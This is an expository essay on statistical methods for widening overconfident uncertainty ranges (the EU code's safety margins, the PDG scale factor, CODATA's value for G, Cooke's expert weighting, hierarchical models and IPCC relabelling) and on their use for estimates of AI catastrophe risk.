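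The safety margin in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the nearest thing to an inflation factor in current rules (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it choose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, then apply them with a margin that must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. The code's examples include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is close to a request for an error record.

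The code doesn't specify a widening factor, a confidence level or which record of past surprises to use. It also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be multiplied by a factor such as 1.86. A company could instead apply past errors to its capability tests. Suppose its threshold is 50% success on a set of dangerous tasks and its new model scores 30%. If outside testers later raised the scores of the company's earlier models by up to 25 points, the new model's 20-point margin is too small.

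This correction moves the estimate in one direction rather than widening it in both. A one-sided correction also suits most of the code's other examples better than a wider range, because they make the risk higher than the company's estimate. Models can become more capable after the assessment, tests can miss some of what a model can do, and people can get around safeguards.

The code does well on reversibility. Before putting a model on the market, a company has to send the EU's AI Office a report that includes details of its safety margins. If the details are numerical, the Office can work out what the company would have concluded without the margins.

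### Careful and careless experts

The critics' best argument is that widening every expert's ranges by the same factor makes careful experts' ranges too wide because of other people's mistakes. Suppose half of a group of experts state the right standard deviation and the other half state one that is three times too small. Widening all their 90% ranges by a factor of 2.34 makes the ranges contain the truth 90% of the time across the group, but the careful experts' ranges then contain it 99.99% of the time and the careless experts' only 80%. The table shows the expected interval scores, in units of the stated standard deviation.

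| | Careful experts | Careless experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No widening | 4.1 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| 2.34 for everyone | 7.7 | 13.4 | 10.5 |
| 1 for the careful, 3 for the careless | 4.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |

The common factor makes the careful experts' scores almost twice as bad, but still gives about two thirds of the improvement an analyst could get by knowing exactly who was careless. It greatly helps a decision-maker who relies on the whole group but hurts one who relies on a single careful expert.

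Critics can also object that experts may narrow their ranges in anticipation of the widening. An expert who believes in a range of 0.01% to 0.3%, and knows that the analyst will apply a factor of 1.86, can state 0.02% to 0.14% instead. The widening then restores the range the expert believes in, without correcting any overconfidence in it. If the analyst later builds a new error record from such narrowed ranges, the normalised errors will be 1.86 times as large. This will increase the new factor and give experts a reason to narrow their ranges again.

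To discourage experts from shrinking their ranges to offset the widening, analysts usually grade the ranges as originally stated, using a proper scoring rule. An expert who shrinks a range will then score worse on average. This works for quantities with known outcomes but not for estimates of AI catastrophe, where the analyst can at least collect the ranges before announcing the widening factor.

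Shlyakhter defended a common factor because analysts can rarely ask experts to judge the quality of every study. Exempting experts who claim to have been careful would not work either, since overconfident experts are the most likely to think their ranges need no correction. A common factor is a reasonable default as long as analysts can't tell which experts were careful. The last third of the possible improvement would require factors that vary with the quality of each estimate.

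## Setting the factor estimate by estimate

An analyst who wants to widen some uncertainty ranges more than others needs evidence about which ones to widen more. That evidence can be independent measurements that disagree by more than their error bars allow, an expert's poor score on questions with known answers, or a forecaster's history of large errors. Physicists and risk analysts have rules for using each kind. For AI catastrophe, there is less evidence than there appears to be, mainly because the people making the estimates share assumptions.

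### Widening an average when its measurements disagree

The Particle Data Group (PDG), an international collaboration, averages published measurements of each particle property. It weights every measurement by 1/δ², where δ is the stated standard deviation, and then checks whether the measurements scatter more than they should. The PDG's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) defines a scale factor S for N measurements xᵢ with average x̄:

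χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / δᵢ²

S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

If the error bars are right and the errors are independent, χ² is N − 1 on average, so S should be near 1. When S is above 1, the group multiplies the uncertainty of the average by S. When S is 1 or less, it leaves the uncertainty unchanged, and when S is very large, it may not average the data.

Suppose three laboratories report 100 ± 2, 104 ± 2 and 108 ± 2. The average is 104, with an uncertainty of 2/√3 ≈ 1.2. The outer measurements each miss the average by two standard deviations, so χ² is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and S is √(8/2) = 2. Multiplying the uncertainty by S gives 104 ± 2.3. If the laboratories had reported 103, 104 and 105, S would have been 0.5 and the result would have stayed at 104 ± 1.2.

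The rule never moves the central value, and a reader can undo it by dividing the stated error by S. The PDG reasons that at least one experiment has probably understated its error, and since nobody knows which, it assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. The factor varies from one average to the next, but within each average the rule still applies blanket widening.

Imprecise measurements could hide a conflict between precise ones. Adding a fourth result of 104 ± 20 to the example leaves χ² at 8 but raises N − 1 to 3, which lowers S from 2 to 1.6. The PDG therefore calculates S only from measurements whose error is below 3√N times the unscaled error of the average. Here that limit is about 7, so the calculation leaves out the fourth result.

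With few measurements, S is also very noisy. If three error bars are exactly right, S will exceed 1 by chance 37% of the time, and the rule will widen the range unnecessarily. If all three are half as wide as they should be, S will be 1 or less 22% of the time, and the rule will leave the range unchanged.

### Newton's gravitational constant

CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the fundamental constants, uses a similar rule with a stricter target. It multiplies the uncertainties by an expansion factor large enough to bring every measurement within two standard deviations of the final value. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2024) reports a factor of 3.9 for Newton's gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity. Before this expansion, the worst of the 16 measurements was 7.75 standard deviations too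 high and another was 6.80 too low. The PDG's formula would have given a factor of about 3.6.

The factor depends on the data. The same adjustment uses a factor of 1.7 for measurements on hydrogen and similar atoms and 2.5 for a group of measurements related to the fine-structure constant, and it does not change the data on silicon crystals.

The highest values of G came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, which published 6.67559 ± 0.00027 in 2001 and 6.67554 ± 0.00016 in 2013 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). If these had been the only two measurements, S would have been 0.16 and nobody would have widened the uncertainties. But the recommended value is 6.67430 ± 0.00015, and if that is close to the true value, both results are too high by several of their own standard deviations. S can't detect an error that all the measurements share. For example, adding 10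 to each of the three invented measurements above would leave their S at exactly 2.

Checks within one experiment can miss such an error too. The French team ran its balance in two modes, and the two results differed by only 106 ± 104 parts per million, according to *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026).

In 2016 the balance moved to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where a team repeated the experiment with some modifications. The project took ten years, according to NIST. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.67366 ± 0.00020, about seven combined standard deviations below the French result from the same apparatus.

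The new value also provides a small test of the expansion factor, because the committee chose 3.9 before anyone knew the new value. The committee applies the factor to each measurement as well as to their average. With the new measurement's uncertainty multiplied by 3.9, the new value lies 0.8 combined standard deviations below the recommended value. Without that multiplication, the gap is 2.6 standard deviations, which looks like a failure of the factor.

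Cowan's model of uncertain error bars goes further and widens each measurement separately. If v is the stated variance, d is the distance between the measurement and the fitted value, and r is again the relative uncertainty in the stated standard deviation, the revised variance is

(v + 2r²d²) / (1 + 2r²)

With r = 0.5, a measurement that misses by one standard deviation keeps the same error bar, and one that is exactly right has its error bar narrowed by 18%. A miss of 7.75 standard deviations makes the error bar about 4.5 times as wide, so the outlier has little influence on the average.

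This is an improvement if the outlier is wrong. The PDG warns that quite often the main body of the data is wrong instead, and a rule that widens the ranges of results that disagree with the majority then widens the range of the one laboratory that got it right. Someone who forecasts much faster AI progress than the consensus could be in the same position, as the superforecasters' 2021 forecast of mathematics scores showed.

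### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts directly. Before estimating the quantity of interest, they answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each question they usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divides the possible answers into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring:

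T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of questions, pₖ is the stated probability of bin k, and sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in that bin. The calibration score C is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score I measures how much more concentrated the expert's distributions are than a flat one. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off.

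Suppose two experts answer 20 questions. The first expert's bins contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the answers, exactly as they should, so T is 0 and C is 1. The second expert's bins contain 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight answers fell outside the 90% ranges instead of two, T is 12.4 and C is about 0.006. Even if the second expert's narrower ranges give twice the information score, that expert gets only about 1% of the weight.

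So Cooke's method has no inflation factor. It gives overconfident experts less weight but leaves their ranges unchanged. This works if someone in the group is well calibrated, but few experts are. Calleo found that 75% of the 453 experts in 45 published studies had a calibration score below 0.05. In one study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, yet the method gave 98% of the weight to one of them. The analyst would still have had to widen that expert's ranges.

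Early tests made the method look better than it was. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts that it beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but Cooke and a colleague had graded it with its own scoring formula, on the same questions that set the weights. Tests on new questions are less flattering:

- **Real studies.** *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) set the weights without the question being predicted, and repeated this for each question. A rival Bayesian method usually beat Cooke's. It beat equal weights and randomly chosen experts more clearly, which suggests that Cooke's weights were the strongest of the three alternatives.
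- **Simulated experts.** Calleo generated panels of eight experts and tested them on 40 new questions. Weights without a cut-off improved the score by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. With the cut-off that looked best on the test questions, the results ranged from 6% better to 1% worse, because one or two experts ended up with nearly all the weight.

The simulations include experts who are badly calibrated by design, which gives the weights something to find.

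Another problem is that the studies asked few questions, with a median of ten. If the overconfident expert above had answered only ten questions, with the same proportions in each bin, C would have been 0.10 instead of 0.006, and a score of 0.10 is only weak evidence of overconfidence. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

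Questions whose answers share a common cause provide even less evidence. The study of political violence asked about the same kinds of attacks in several regions and periods, so one worldwide surge could push many answers into the same bin. Calleo estimates that the study's 21 questions gave about as much information as 11 independent ones. In simulations with strongly related questions, Cooke's test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. Correcting for this made the scores fairer but didn't improve the combined forecasts, because the uncorrected method scored every expert too low but still ranked them sensibly.

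Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If every pair has a correlation of at least ρ, the effective number of questions can't exceed about 3.7/ρ, however many the analyst asks. With a correlation of 0.25, the ceiling is about 15.

### Pulling short records towards the average

A forecaster's own errors give the most relevant inflation factor, but with only a few errors that factor is mostly luck. A hierarchical model combines it with the factors of other forecasters or groups. It assumes that the logarithms of the true factors follow a normal curve with variance τ². If the errors themselves are roughly normal, the logarithm of a factor estimated from n of them has a variance of about 1/(2n), so the model gives the forecaster's own record a weight of

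w = τ² / (τ² + 1/(2n))

and the overall average the remaining 1 − w.

Bailey's five main data sets can supply the average. Dividing their 95% bounds by 1.96 gives factors from 1.8 to 4.6, with a geometric mean of 2.6 and a τ² of 0.19. The table shows the model's results for a new group whose own errors suggest a factor of 1 or 5.

| Past errors | Weight on own record | Own factor 1 becomes | Own factor 5 becomes |
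|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 43% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 79% | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 95% | 1.05 | 4.8 |

When a group has no past errors on record, the model reduces to blanket widening. As the record grows, the model gradually replaces the common factor with the group's own, so an analyst doesn't have to decide when a record is long enough to trust.

A few past outcomes may be enough to separate careful experts from careless ones. In the earlier example, the careless half of the experts stated a standard deviation three times too small. If an expert drawn from the whole group has five past errors of one stated standard deviation each, which is typical for a careful expert, the odds are about 26 to 1 that this expert is careful. A single error of three stated standard deviations gives odds of 18 to 1 that the expert is careless. These odds are too high, because real experts don't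 fall into two distinct types and heavy tails would make a single large error weaker evidence. They still suggest that a handful of independent outcomes per expert could recover much of what a common factor loses.

The model fails when the new group doesn't belong with the others, and forecasters of social change may not resemble laboratories. When errors share a cause, n overstates the number of independent errors, and the model gives too much weight to a short record.

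### Widening by judgement in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has widened ranges without a formula. For its 2013 report, it took the range of warming between the 5th and 95th percentiles of climate models' results, which would be a 90% range if the models captured all the uncertainty. The panel called this range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, to allow for uncertainties that the models left out.

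Under a normal curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side and a 66% range extends 0.954. The new label therefore implies an inflation factor of

1.645 / 0.954 ≈ 1.72

For the highest emissions scenario, the models' 90% range for warming by the end of the century was 2.6 to 4.8 °C. If that is treated as a 66% range instead, the 90% range becomes about 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and the chance of more than 4.8 °C rises from 5% to 17%. The range widens by a factor of about 1.7, which is close to the 1.86 from physical measurements, although the panel didn't take its factor from an error record.

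Because "likely" means *at least* 66%, 1.72 is the largest factor consistent with the label. If the panel thought the range had an 80% chance of containing the truth, the factor would be only 1.28, and readers can't tell which probability the panel meant. The method keeps the models' limits visible, and unlike S, it can allow for errors that all the models share. By its 2021 report, the panel needed the method less for temperature projections, because it could combine the models with observations of past warming.

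An analyst could relabel an estimate of AI catastrophe in the same way. Treating an expert's 90% range of 0.1% to 10% as a 66% range, and widening it on the log-odds scale, gives a new 90% range of about 0.02% to 38%. Choosing 66% would be as much a matter of judgement as choosing a factor.

### What the rules would need for AI catastrophe

| Rule | What it needs | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
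| Scale factor | Several independent estimates, each with its author's own range | Many estimates, few with such ranges, and none clearly independent |
| Cooke's weighting | Test questions answered by the people who estimate the risk | Answers from the 2022 tournament, with only a few about AI |
| Hierarchical factor | A track record for each forecaster | Short-range records for tournament participants, and growing ones for the expert panel |
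| Relabelling | A judgement about what the estimates leave out | Nothing more is needed, but nothing can test the judgement |

Analysts could try Cooke's method on the tournament now, because its participants answered questions that have since closed and also estimated the chance of extinction. Weighting them this way would probably not change the combined estimate much, since short-run accuracy showed no significant correlation with views on long-run risk. And if the AI questions had the correlation of 0.7 assumed earlier, even hundreds of them would provide only about as much information as five independent questions.

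A hierarchical model would give such a short record little weight. The superforecasters' factor of 1.46 rests on the equivalent of 1.3 independent errors. Combining it with the average from Bailey's fields, which gets two thirds of the weight, gives a factor of about 2.1.

A more basic problem is that the scale factor depends on what counts as a measurement. If the superforecasters' and experts' medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, each have the tenfold range assumed earlier, S is 1.04, so the disagreement justifies almost no widening. Averaging the two even narrows the range, to between 0.2% and 6%. Treating each participant as a separate measurement gives an S of about 2.8, because individual answers varied so widely. But the average of, say, 120 independent measurements is so precise that, even after multiplying its uncertainty by 2.8, its 90% range would extend less than a factor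 of two in the odds either way.

That precision is false because the estimates are not independent. Specialists in AI risk read the same papers and often reason through the same steps. People who find the arguments convincing are also more likely to become specialists, so agreement among specialists partly reflects who joined the field. Superforecasters also share habits, such as starting from how often similar events happened in the past, which could make all their estimates too low if advanced AI has no good precedent.

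Shared errors do double damage, since they make the average less accurate and also make the estimates agree. If true errors are k times as large as stated, and any two have a correlation of ρ, then S² is on average

k²(1 − ρ)

Suppose ten experts state standard deviations half as large as they should be, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. S² is then 4 × 0.25 = 1 on average, so the scatter matches the stated uncertainties and the rule leaves them unchanged. But the true uncertainty of the experts' average is 5.6 times the calculated one, and with 100 such experts it would be 17 times. Adding one estimate based on different premises would help more than adding 90 based on the same ones.
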